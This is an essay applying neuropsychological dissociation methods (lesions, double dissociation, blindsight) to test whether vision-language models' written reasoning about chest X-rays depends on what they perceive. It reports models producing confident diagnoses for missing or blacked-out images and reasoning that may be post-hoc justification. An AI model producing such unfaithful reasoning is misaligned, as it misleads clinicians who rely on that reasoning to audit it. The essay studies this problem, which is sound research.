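# Using neuropsychological dissociation to test whether an AI model's stated reasoning depends on what it perceives

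## What it means for stated reasoning to be independent of perception

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. Given a chest X-ray, a model may write that a pale shadow lies over the base of the left lung, that the shadow hides the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, that a hidden corner usually means fluid, and that the patient therefore has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The steps follow from one another, and the diagnosis may well be right, but readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the model described the shadow because it detected one in the image or because chest X-ray reports often contain similar sentences.

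When brain damage impairs one ability but spares another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation and infer that the two abilities depend on at least partly different mechanisms. Researchers can damage an AI model far more precisely than a stroke damages a brain, and can undo the damage afterwards, so it makes sense to try the same inference on a model's perception and reasoning.

Whether a model's stated reasoning depends on what it perceives matters because people read that reasoning to check what the model is doing. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to write like a radiologist thinking aloud, and presents its reasoning as something clinicians can audit. In the paper's reader study, radiologists felt more confident after reading the full reasoning than after seeing only a list of findings,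 by about half a point on a five-point scale, though the size of that effect is very uncertain because the study had only two radiologists and ten cases. Yet the last stage of training rewarded the model only for naming the right abnormalities in the right format, with a penalty for writing fewer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). No part of the reward compared the description with the X-ray. An accurate description may still help a model name the right abnormality, so this kind of training can produce descriptions based on the image, but it doesn't require them. If the descriptions don't depend on the image, a doctor who reads them becomes more confident without learning anything more about the X-ray.

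### How an image reaches the words

At the core of a vision-language model sits an ordinary language model, which represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. Two further parts turn an image into vectors of the same kind. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that Qwen (2025), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes in its technical report, is a typical case. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called the merger then compresses every two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 56 × 56 patches and so 28 × 28 = 784 visual tokens, the figure that *VTCBench* (2025) gives. The visual tokens then take their place in the language model's input like any others, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the preceding generation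 of Qwen models. From there on, the X-ray and the question form a single sequence. (Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder straight into the first three layers of the language model, so anyone who wants to cut off its sight has more than one route to block.)

The language model processes this sequence in layers. At each position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, a picture of these networks that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every component reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back. The final state is therefore a plain sum, which *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) spells out:

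final state = initial state + update 1 + update 2 + … + update *n*

The sum is what makes precise damage possible, since a researcher can delete or replace one update and leave the other components in place. (Their outputs may still shift, because later components read what earlier ones wrote.)

Some of these components, the attention heads, move information from one position to another. One part of a head determines which positions it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. As *What's in the Image?* (2024) explains, information can move from the visual tokens to the words of the question and answer, but not the reverse. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) likens this to retrieval, with the text issuing a query and the image supplying the content. So the word "shadow" in the model's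 answer depends on the X-ray only to the extent that attention heads have moved information about the X-ray into the text.

Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, complicates this. A model writes one token at a time and reads its earlier tokens to produce the next. Once it has written "a shadow at the left base", later steps can rely on that phrase instead of the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a test of whether reasoning about images is faithful, reports a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL, whose attention to the image decays as it reasons.

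Researchers have three main tools for examining a model's internal states. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from those states, such as whether the X-ray shows fluid. If a probe succeeds on new images, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it.

An ablation disables a component of a model, much as a lesion disables part of the brain. The component's output has to be replaced with zero, an average, or the value from another input. This choice can change the result, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in reviewing the method. Kim and colleagues use averages because the component may never normally output zero, in which case the test would measure the model's reaction to noise. Even with averages, a small effect is hard to interpret. In one of their models, for four images in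 five, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the model's output score, because many heads transfer the image information together.

In a state swap, usually called activation patching, researchers take an internal state from a model's run on one input and insert it into a run on another, as defined in *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments. If a state from an X-ray with fluid changes the model's answer on a clear X-ray from "no" to "yes", that state can carry the information that decides the answer. The textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in saying that swaps permit "definitive causal claims", because a swap can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that did not carry the information in the ordinary run. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which this happened. Vilas, Adolfi and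 colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, add a lesson from neuroscience that finding a part that affects a behaviour does not explain what the part does.

### Three claims in the word "independent"

Internal perception here means the information about the input in a model's internal states, whether or not the model puts it into words. The term does not imply that the model has experiences. Stated reasoning is the text in which the model explains how it reaches an answer. Faithfulness is how closely that text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

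Calling stated reasoning "independent" of internal perception can mean that the two abilities are separable, so that damage can remove either one and leave the other intact. The evidence for this is selective damage, preferably in both directions, a pattern called double dissociation. In people, language and thought dissociate in at least one direction. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, describe patients with global aphasia who have lost nearly all language but can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. But separable abilities may still work together all the time. A photocopier's scanner and printer can each fail while the other still works, yet every copy depends on both.

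A different claim is that reasoning *can* run without perception. Researchers can test this by removing the image and checking whether the reasoning continues. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step but supplied no X-ray. Every model reported disease every time. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found the same behavior in leading commercial models and called these confident descriptions of absent images "mirages". The claim is therefore true of these models, which can produce a fluent diagnosis without an image.

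The doctor, however, is worried about whether reasoning *does* run without perception when the image is present. The mirages don't establish this, because a model that can reason without an image may still use one when it is there, just as a person who can recite a poem from memory may still read it off an open page. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images. Testing whether reasoning runs without perception in the presence of an image requires an experiment in which the image stays in place and only its content changes.

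In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays, then kept each question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. The new patient either matched the original patient on the finding in question or was the opposite. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64.3% of the answers it had got right with the image, so it can answer without looking, though some agreement on yes-or-no questions is expected by chance. But when an image was present, its content affected the answers. The model changed 25.7% of its correct answers when the new X-ray matched on the finding, and 48.4% when it did not. The difference of 22.7 percentage points is the part of the change that depends on what the X-ray shows. These results support the claim that the model can answer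 without perception, but count against the claim that it does so whenever an image is present.

In the same study, LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, instead answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the image change reversed the finding and 13.6% when it did not, so it reacted to the change but not to what the image showed. A different answer after an image change is therefore weak evidence of perception unless the new answer matches what the new image shows.

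Dependence can also vary within one model. Sharma and colleagues blacked out the part of each X-ray that showed the disease and counted how often the models reported the disease anyway. MedGemma 1.5, Google's medical model, still reported a collapsed lung in 75% of cases but never a pleural effusion. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still reported an effusion in 75% of cases but never an enlarged heart. Signs elsewhere in the image might justify some of these reports. Even so, whether the reasoning of any of these models depends on what it perceives probably has to be answered separately for each kind of finding.

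### Perception and reasoning share one way out

Lotfinia and colleagues could measure answers easily because each was one word long. Written reasoning is harder to measure. A patient who cannot speak can still move a chess piece, which shows an examiner abilities that the loss of speech would otherwise hide. Most vision-language models have no such alternative, since they express both what they perceive and how they reason as text. If a model writes "the lung bases are clear" about an image with an obvious shadow there, it may have failed to detect the shadow, or it may have detected it and written something else. If it mentions the shadow, it may have guessed.

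*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when an image is present, one cannot tell from the output alone whether the model's response came from the image. The paper therefore compares the responses with and without the image, labels the case accordingly, and tests whether a probe can recover the label from the model's internal states. The label is only a proxy for whether the model used the image. The two responses can match because the model did not use the image, or because the image and the model's prior expectations pointed to the same answer.

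*SPD-Faith Bench* shows why perception needs to be measured carefully. It tests models on pairs of pictures with several differences between them. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for perceiving the differences and 58.3% for the faithfulness of its reasoning about them. The benchmark also describes cases in which a model attends to the correct region but writes an explanation that conflicts with it, which it calls "Perception-Reasoning Dissociation". The gap between the scores does not establish a dissociation, because one task may be harder than the other. Attention to a region also does not establish that the model took in what the region shows. Kim and colleagues found that how much an attention head contributes to the answer need not correspond to how much attention it pays to the image. Measuring perception without relying on the model's words therefore requires probes to test what its internal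 states contain, and swaps and ablations to test what those states do.

### Coherence, correctness and agreement with the image

Stated reasoning also needs a measure, and at least three are available. Researchers can score it for coherence (whether each step follows from the last), correctness (whether the conclusion is right) or agreement with the image (whether its descriptions of the image are true).

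*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) makes the last of these workable by splitting each chain into perception steps, which claim to report something visible, and reasoning steps, which infer something from earlier steps. Only perception steps can agree or disagree with the image. The paper calls this agreement "visual faithfulness", which differs from faithfulness as defined above. It describes models that reach the right answer through details that are not in the picture, and models that describe the picture accurately but then reason to a wrong answer. Another vision-language model, the judge, labels the steps. The best judge's labels correlated with human labels at 0.93 on which steps were perception steps, but at 0.69 on whether those steps were true to the image.

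Human experts find the same divergence. Sharma and colleagues had three radiologists rate reasoning about 300 X-rays on five-point scales, without knowing who or what had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than MedGemma 1.5 on whether the steps supported one another (4.26 to 3.99), but lower on whether the reasoning put findings in the right place (3.50 to 4.34).

In a later test by the same group, the gap between coherence and correctness was even wider. On a set of hospital X-rays, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 4.29 out of 5 for how well its steps supported one another, but it identified the disease in only 1.3% of the abnormal images. Sharma and colleagues note that it called nearly all the images normal. This probably explains both results, since going from "the lungs are clear" to "this X-ray is normal" is coherent even when the lungs aren't clear. Such errors are hard for readers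 to notice. Mahowald and colleagues describe a common fallacy that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, and trace it to everyday experience, in which coherent sentences come from people who are thinking.

A chain could pass all three tests and still be unfaithful. Uppaal and colleagues describe how a model's internal states may lead to the answer without going through the written chain, which serves as a justification after the fact. The description of the shadow would then be true, the argument sound and the diagnosis right, but the model would have reached the same diagnosis without the written chain. Scoring the text cannot detect this, however good the judge is. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, instead tests whether the reasoning is "load-bearing" by altering the written steps to see whether the answer changes.

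## How double dissociation supports an inference, and where it fails

Researchers can learn how a model works by interfering with it, for example by altering its written steps to see whether its answer changes. Neuropsychologists have drawn similar inferences from the effects of strokes, head injuries and surgery since the nineteenth century, and they have argued at length about when those inferences hold. Their arguments apply to AI models with few changes, and AI researchers can make the same mistakes they did.

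### Teuber's argument

Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out that even if patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may not be specifically visual. Telling things apart by sight may just be easier to disturb than telling them apart by touch (recounted in Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*, *Mind & Language*).

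Karl Lashley found that rats lost the habit of running a complex maze when more than about 15% of the cortex was gone, wherever the damage lay, but the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as half. A rat with 30% damage would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one, but this would not show that rats have separate brain parts for easy and hard mazes.

Teuber's remedy was to look for a patient with damage somewhere else and the opposite pattern, impaired touch and spared vision. Call the patient with temporal damage A and this one B. A fails the visual test and B passes it, so visual discrimination depends on the area A has lost and not on the area B has lost. B also fails the touch test that A passed, so touch is not simply less vulnerable to brain damage than vision. Teuber called this combined pattern double dissociation and thought it necessary for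 "conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz replied in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, and later described the argument as pragmatic, "but no less valuable for that".

### HM and KF

The best-known example comes from research on memory. In the 1960s most psychologists thought information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. A patient known as HM could not form new long-term memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes. He could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory was intact. The model explains this because HM had lost only the later stage.

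KF, who had a severe injury to the left parietal lobe, was a much bigger problem for the chain model. When he heard two digits, he could repeat only the first. On that model he should have had great trouble learning anything new, yet he performed normally on a standard test of learning pairs of items. Tim Shallice, who later studied KF with Elizabeth Warrington, recalled telling her when she first described the case that it was "theoretically impossible". The two patients together favour a model in which some information reaches long-term memory without passing through the store that digit tests measure.

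KF's case was the main evidence against the claim that information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, because he could repeat very few digits but still learned normally. His case alone could be explained by repeating digits being a harder task than learning. HM's case ruled that out, because he could repeat digits normally but had severe difficulty learning new facts and events.

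If a vision-language model's stated reasoning depends on its internal perception, the two also form a chain. A model that detects a shadow on an X-ray but draws the wrong conclusion from it resembles HM, and is not evidence against the chain. The informative case would be a model that resembles KF, with perception gone and reasoning intact. Mirages, in which a model describes a missing X-ray, fit this pattern if reasoning is measured by its coherence, but not if it is measured by its agreement with the image. KF got the answers right, whereas a description of a missing X-ray can be right only by luck.

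### One shared resource

Shallice used the term "resource artefact" for dissociations that arise because two tasks need different amounts of the same resource. His simplest example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a partly damaged reading system will fail on them first, and we don't need to suppose that each kind of word has its own system.

Teuber's remedy was supposed to deal with this, and it does if the comparison is the right one. Let *R* be the amount of resource left in a damaged system, and let *g*₁(*R*) and *g*₂(*R*) be the scores it produces on two tasks. Assume only that more of the resource never makes either score worse. Then for any two patients A and B:

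if *R*(A) ≥ *R*(B), then *g*₁(*R*(A)) ≥ *g*₁(*R*(B)) and *g*₂(*R*(A)) ≥ *g*₂(*R*(B))

If both tasks depend on a single resource, the patient with less damage to it does at least as well as the other patient on both tasks. A single resource therefore cannot produce a crossover, in which each patient does better than the other on one task.

It can, however, produce something that looks very similar. Suppose scores on Task I hold up under moderate damage and then collapse, while scores on Task II fall steadily.

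| | Damage | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30% | 90 | 63 |
| Patient B | 70% | 10 | 27 |

A is better at Task I than at Task II, and B is better at Task II than at Task I. B is also worse than A on both tasks, and two levels of damage to a single system explain all four scores, though many people would call this pattern a double dissociation. If B had scored 75 on Task II, damage to a single system would not explain the scores, because B would have done better than A on that task but still worse on Task I.

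The error is comparing a patient's score on one task with the same patient's score on another, because the two scores have no common unit. If the examiner awarded twice as many marks for Task II, A would score 126 on it and appear "better" at Task II, though A's brain had not changed. Comparing patients with each other on the same task avoids the problem, since rescaling a task never changes who did better on it. Comparisons of AI models' scores need the same care. For instance, the gap between GLM-4.5V's scores for perception and for faithful reasoning comes from comparing different tasks within one system.

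### Telling a real gap from noise

Test scores are noisy, which weakens the argument even when the definitions are right. Neuropsychologists often count a score as impaired if it falls below a cutoff, such as two standard deviations below the average for healthy people. If the cutoff on Task II is 70, a patient who scores 69 counts as impaired and one who scores 71 counts as normal, although a retest might reverse their results. Two patients can therefore meet the textbook definition, each impaired on a different task and normal on the other, without differing reliably from each other on both tasks. Davies notes that one damaged system could account for such a pair.

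John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and colleagues addressed part of the problem by also requiring a significant difference between the patient's two scores. Their Revised Standardized Difference Test estimates whether that difference is larger than the differences healthy people show. According to *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge*, a study of a single patient, the test uses the patient's two scores, along with the means, standard deviations and correlation between the tasks in a group of healthy controls.

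Whether a patient's gap between two tasks is unusual depends heavily on how the tasks correlate in healthy people. If scores are in standard deviations and the tasks correlate at *r*, the gaps among healthy people have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2*r*). Take a patient who is 2.5 standard deviations below average on one task and 1.0 below on the other, a gap of 1.5. When *r* is 0.8, healthy people's gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.63, and the patient's gap is 2.4 times that, which is rare. When *r* is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 1.26, and many healthy people have a gap as large as the patient's. The full test also allows for uncertainty in the controls' averages, which are estimated from a small group, and *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* reports that the test keeps error rates under control even when the group is small.

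Patients A and B in the table could both pass this test, so it can supplement the crossover comparison but not replace it. Running the test many times also makes false positives more likely. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* ran it 56 times and accepted only p-values below 0.0009, which is 0.05 divided by 56. By the same rule, a researcher who disables a thousand attention heads one at a time would need a threshold of 0.00005.

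When testing a model, the nearest substitute for healthy human controls is probably the same model with random damage of the same size, repeated hundreds of times. If disabling a chosen set of components opens a bigger performance gap between two tasks than nearly all the random damage does, the gap depends on which components were disabled, not just on the amount of damage.

### Crossover without separate systems

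A reliable crossover rules out a single shared resource. It is still a long way from showing that two tasks use separate systems. Suppose that two modules, M1 and M2, each work at a level between 0 and 100, and that both tasks use both:

Task I = 0.8 × M1 + 0.2 × M2

Task II = 0.2 × M1 + 0.8 × M2

Undamaged, the system scores 100 on each task. With M1 at half strength, it scores 60 on Task I and 90 on Task II. With M2 at half strength, it scores 90 on Task I and 60 on Task II. The crossover is perfect, even though the system needs both modules intact to score 100 on either task.

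Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, made the same point against Shallice using an example of two modules for recognising shapes, one of which handles rectangles more easily and the other ovals. Slight damage to either module removes only its ability to recognise the shape it handles less easily. Glymour concluded that a crossover lets us infer that some module contributes to one ability and a different module to the other, but not that either ability could do without the other's module.

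This limits what any lesion experiment can show about stated reasoning. Even if one ablation impaired only a model's descriptions of X-rays and another impaired only the inferences it draws from them, every inference the undamaged model writes might still depend on what it detected in the image.

A double dissociation can occur even in a system without separate modules. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with blind spots in different places. One sees normally at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other the reverse. They form a double dissociation, but the cells that handle 9 degrees and those that handle 15 are parts of one continuous map. It is easy to mistake places for modules in vision-language models too, because their visual tokens form a grid. Deleting the tokens that cover the base of the left lung would impair questions about fluid on the left and spare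 those about the right, and deleting the tokens on the other side would do the reverse. That result would not show that the model has a separate module for each lung.

### When one score rises as the other falls

Everything so far assumes that more of a resource never lowers performance. Without that assumption, even a crossover can come from a single process. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) raised this possibility for both single and double dissociations in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*. In the simplest case, which Henson (2011) explains in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, one measure rises with the process's output while the other falls.

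A bias towards answering "yes" or "no" can produce a double dissociation. LLaVA-Med-7B always answers "yes", so it is right about every diseased image and wrong about every clear one. Suppose that one ablation pushes another model towards "yes" and a different ablation pushes it towards "no". The first version will do better on diseased images and the second on clear ones. Because the ablations changed only the model's bias, this crossover is not evidence of separate mechanisms for detecting disease and recognising health.

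Dunn and Kirsner proposed a more demanding pattern, the reversed association, in which two scores move together between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. For example, a system might score 20, 50 and 80 on Task I and 30, 70 and 40 on Task II across three conditions. Both scores rise from the first condition to the second, but from the second to the third, the Task I score rises while the Task II score falls. A single process cannot produce this pattern if each score only rises or only falls as the process strengthens, because the two scores would then always move together or always move in opposite directions. In the X-ray example, a third ablation that made the model worse on both diseased and clear images would show that something besides the bias had changed.

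Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, worked out what else follows from a reversed association, and the answer is not much. Dunn and Kirsner had held that the processes behind it must be functionally independent, meaning that neither is fixed by the other. Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample. Let one process have strength *p*, with *p* at or above zero, and let the other be completely determined by it, with strength −*p*². If one task depends on the sum of the two processes and the other on *p* alone, the scores are:

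Task I = *p* − *p*²

Task II = *p*

As *p* grows from 0.2 to 0.5, Task I rises from 0.16 to 0.25, then falls back to 0.16 as *p* reaches 0.8, while Task II rises throughout. The tasks show this reversed association even though one of the two underlying processes completely determines the other. A researcher who found the same pattern between a model's perception and its reasoning therefore could not conclude that the reasoning was independent of the perception. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that if both tasks are known to improve as the process strengthens, a plain crossover is enough to reject a single process, and a reversed association is not needed.

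Psychologists already apply this reasoning to the relation between perceiving something and reporting it. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) discusses experiments in which viewers respond to a target that appears just after a briefly flashed shape and hides it. Under some conditions, lengthening the delay between the shape and the target increases the shape's effect on response times but makes viewers worse at saying what the shape was. If both measures rose with a single source of conscious information, they could not change in opposite directions. Unlike a single dissociation, this design does not require proof that viewers saw nothing at all, which is notoriously hard to establish.

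Schmidt and Biafora add that both measures have to concern the same feature. If the flashed object's shape affects response times, asking viewers whether they saw its colour doesn't test whether they saw its shape. Likewise, if a probe can detect from a model's internal states that an X-ray shows fluid, that is poor evidence about a written sentence saying that the shadow hides the angle of the diaphragm, because the model may represent the diagnosis without representing that detail.

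### The assumptions, in brains and in models

Davies lists three assumptions that neuropsychologists make when they draw conclusions about the normal mind from patients. Some of these assumptions are much easier to check in AI models.

Universality is the assumption that all healthy people have the same mental architecture. Without it, HM and KF could have had differently organised memories before their injuries. Researchers can avoid this problem within a single model by copying it exactly and damaging each copy in a different place. The problem returns when they generalise to other models, which can differ even in whether their answers depend on what the image shows.

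Subtractivity is the assumption that damage can remove components but cannot add new ones, so that what remains works as before. This is doubtful for brains. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, revive an objection associated with the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, that patients often regain part of a lost ability, which suggests that wider networks can carry it out. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, likewise points to abilities that survive injury because the remaining regions change how they cooperate. A model with fixed weights cannot relearn anything between the ablation and the test, but its other components may still compensate immediately, which researchers call self-repair. Davies would not count self-repair as a breach of subtractivity, since intact parts may be put to new use without any new part appearing, but it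 can still hide the effect of the damage. With a model, researchers have the advantage of being able to record every remaining component before and after the ablation and see what changed.

The remaining assumption is modularity, that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. In a vision-language model, this is true of the parts that engineers built separately, such as the vision encoder and the language model. But engineers didn't build a separate part for reasoning, and the lesion experiment can't assume that the language model contains one, because that is what it is supposed to test. Researchers can instead disable components one by one and measure how each affects both tasks. Modularity gains some support if the components fall into two clusters, but little if they form a smooth range from mostly visual to mostly inferential.

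### Glymour's limit and Davies's reply

Even if all three assumptions hold, patients' deficits may not be enough to reveal how a mind is organised. Glymour treated this as a mathematical question. He drew a mind as a diagram of inputs, hidden modules and outputs connected by arrows, and supposed that a scientist sees every combination of lost and spared abilities that damage can produce. The scientist succeeds if some method eventually settles on the right diagram, whichever it is.

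A person can hear or read a word and respond by saying it or by pointing to a picture, which makes four abilities. Suppose a diagram of the mind routes all four through one central module. If damage to a part always removes every ability that needs it, the diagram implies that nobody can lose *only* the ability to say written words aloud. A patient with exactly that loss would refute the diagram, because pointing to a picture for a written word shows that written input and the central module work, and repeating a heard word shows that speech works. Glymour showed that this all-or-nothing rule lets researchers distinguish many diagrams, but not some that differ only in redundant structure.

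Glymour then allowed partial damage. If saying written words aloud demands more of the central module than the other abilities do, slight damage to the module removes only that ability, so the patient who had refuted the diagram now fits it. Any of the four abilities might be the most demanding, so the loss of any one of them is consistent with the diagram and with its rivals. Glymour called the attempt to identify modules from deficits alone "hopeless" under these assumptions, though he did not think the whole field was in vain. He advised putting the effort into finding out how much each task demands of each part.

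Measuring how performance on each task declines as damage increases is very hard in patients, because an injury happens once, at one severity. In a model, researchers can routinely disable 10% of a component's units, then 20%, and so on up to all of them, and plot performance on each task. These curves provide the information that Glymour found missing. They don't settle everything, because a model has many components and the effect of damaging one may depend on the state of the others, but the obstacle in models is mostly the amount of work.

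Davies accepts all the counterexamples and denies that they sink the method. In his view cognitive neuropsychologists never had a special rule that takes them from a double dissociation to separate modules. They infer the best explanation, as other scientists do, and evidence can favour an explanation without proving it. For a double dissociation *D*, a theory *S* with separate systems and a theory *C* with one common system, Bayes' theorem gives:

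P(*S* | *D*) / P(*C* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *S*) / P(*D* | *C*)] × [P(*S*) / P(*C*)]

The ratio in the first bracket is how much more likely the observed pattern is if the systems are separate than if there is one common system. Suppose the ratio is four, and other evidence had already made a common system ten times more probable than separate ones. The double dissociation then favours separate systems, but a common system is still two and a half times more probable.

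Both probabilities need justification. As Davies points out, a theory with two modules does not by itself predict a double dissociation in patients, because the theory could be true even if no injury could ever damage one module without the other. Failing to find a double dissociation in patients is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Failing to find one after a thorough search of a model would be stronger evidence, because ablations, unlike strokes, are not limited by where blood vessels run. The probability of *D* under a common system is harder to estimate. Simulations that damage a single network at random can help, but the probability also depends on how many ablations the researcher tries. Someone who tries ten thousand will find a few pairs that show a double dissociation by chance, and a pair picked out afterwards is nearly as likely under one theory as under the other. Choosing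 the ablations in advance, or repeating the result on new images, removes most of that problem.

### The "computational split brain"

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, claims to show a dissociation in language models. Asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11. Asked how to compare decimals, it gave a correct method and worked through the same pair correctly as an example. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that models explain procedures through one internal pathway and carry them out through another. If so, a model's account of how it multiplies, for example, would not reflect the process it uses.

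The main behavioural evidence is an experiment on long multiplication without tools. Three models failed every time they had to multiply two ten-digit numbers directly. When Zhang gave them correct step-by-step instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 got 100% right on five-digit numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash 95% and GPT-4o 5%. On ten-digit numbers all three still scored zero, even though Claude and Gemini got 95–100% of the individual steps right. Their mistakes came in the final addition.

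By the standards above, this is a single dissociation, since the ability to explain the method is spared and the ability to carry it out is impaired. A difference in difficulty is an obvious alternative cause. Describing long multiplication takes about the same number of sentences however long the numbers are, but doing it takes many more steps as they grow. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete ten steps without an error about 82% of the time, and a hundred steps about 13%. Claude's drop from 100% to zero on the same kind of instructions with longer numbers looks a lot like the result for Lashley's rats in the harder maze.

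The results also show no crossover, in which one model beats another at explaining but loses to it at executing. When Zhang had the models write their own step-by-step plans for ten-digit numbers, every step in Claude's and Gemini's plans was correct, compared with only 65% of the steps in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also by far the worst at carrying out a plan on five-digit numbers. A single underlying ability that is stronger in Claude and Gemini than in GPT-4o would produce this pattern.

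Zhang's other evidence comes from the internal representations of a different model, LLaMA2-7B-chat. He gave it 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), an equation, and a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. The representations of the instructions were well apart from those of the equations and the worker sentences, which were closer to each other. Zhang interprets this as two separate pathways. But the equation and the worker sentence both contain the answer, 4256, and the instruction does not, so the distances may only reflect what the texts have in common. Also, as with the blind spots at 9 and 15 degrees, a difference in location does not establish that there are two systems.

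Zhang may still be right about the pathways. Models may well explain arithmetic in one way and do it in another, and the 9.11 example is at least a reason not to treat a correct explanation as evidence of a correct calculation. To test the claim, researchers would need to find one ablation that leaves a model able to multiply but unable to explain how, and another that does the opposite. Each ablated model would have to outperform the other on the task it can still do. The multiplication problems would also have to be short enough for the intact model to solve reliably, because ablation can't impair an ability the model doesn't have.

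## Patients whose reports did not match what they perceived

Some patients with brain damage deny seeing objects they can locate or tell apart. Others describe objects they cannot see, or give confident but false reasons for what they have just done. Each has a counterpart in a vision-language model whose written reasoning doesn't match its internal states, but researchers still disagree about what most of the patient cases show.

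### Blindsight

Most visual signals reach the cortex through the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Damage to it on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In the 1970s Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues tested a patient known as D.B., who had this damage on the right side. He said he saw nothing on his left, but when they made him guess, he could tell an X from an O there. Weiskrantz named this condition blindsight, and in *Blindsight revisited* (1996) he reports that patients who have it insist they are "just guessing". Only a minority of people with this kind of damage have blindsight.

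The most studied patient, G.Y., lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a road accident when he was eight. In one experiment, a spot moved in his blind field, and he used two keys to report its direction and two others to report whether he had any experience of it, however slight. As the spot became fainter against its background, he reported an experience on fewer trials but still judged its direction well. With slow spots, he judged direction well even though he reported no experience.

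Critics suggested that patients might be detecting light that scattered into the healthy half of their visual field. Weiskrantz answers this with a control that uses the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients could not detect a light that fell on this spot, but they could detect the same light in the blind field around it, so scatter does not explain their success. The mismatch is also not only a failure of speech, because monkeys show it too. Cowey and Stoerig trained monkeys without a primary visual cortex on one side to press a panel when there was no light. The monkeys could locate lights in the blind half of their field, yet they pressed the "no light" panel when lights appeared there.

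Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that these patients do see, very poorly and strangely, and are extremely reluctant to say so. His argument uses signal detection theory, which separates the strength of a signal from how strong it has to be before a person says "yes". Suppose that each moment of looking produces a number. With no stimulus the numbers scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and with a stimulus they scatter around *d*′. The person says "I saw something" only if the number is above a criterion *k*. In a forced choice between two intervals, one of which contains the stimulus, the person simply picks the interval with the higher number, so the criterion has no effect. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, then:

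chance of saying "yes" to a stimulus = 1 − Φ(*k* − *d*′)

chance of picking the right interval = Φ(*d*′/√2)

With *d*′ = 2 and *k* = 3, the person says "yes" to only 16% of the stimuli but picks the right interval 92% of the time. A criterion of 3 is about as strict as the one Azzopardi and Cowey measured for G.Y. A single weak signal and a patient who is cautious about saying "yes" are therefore enough to produce results that look like blindsight.

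Changing the question changes the reports. Stoerig and Barth flashed lights in G.Y.'s blind field and asked him to press a key when he "saw" something, which he hardly ever did. When they asked about being "aware" of something instead, he pressed for the same lights across large parts of the field. Finer response scales have a similar effect. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a recent review, notes that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose "weak experience" as well as "seen" or "not seen", though the review does not rule out blindsight.

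Phillips relies partly on the patient S.L., who performed no better than chance on trials where she reported no experience at all. But Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, point out that S.L. was at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time, so whatever she experienced did not help her much with the answers.

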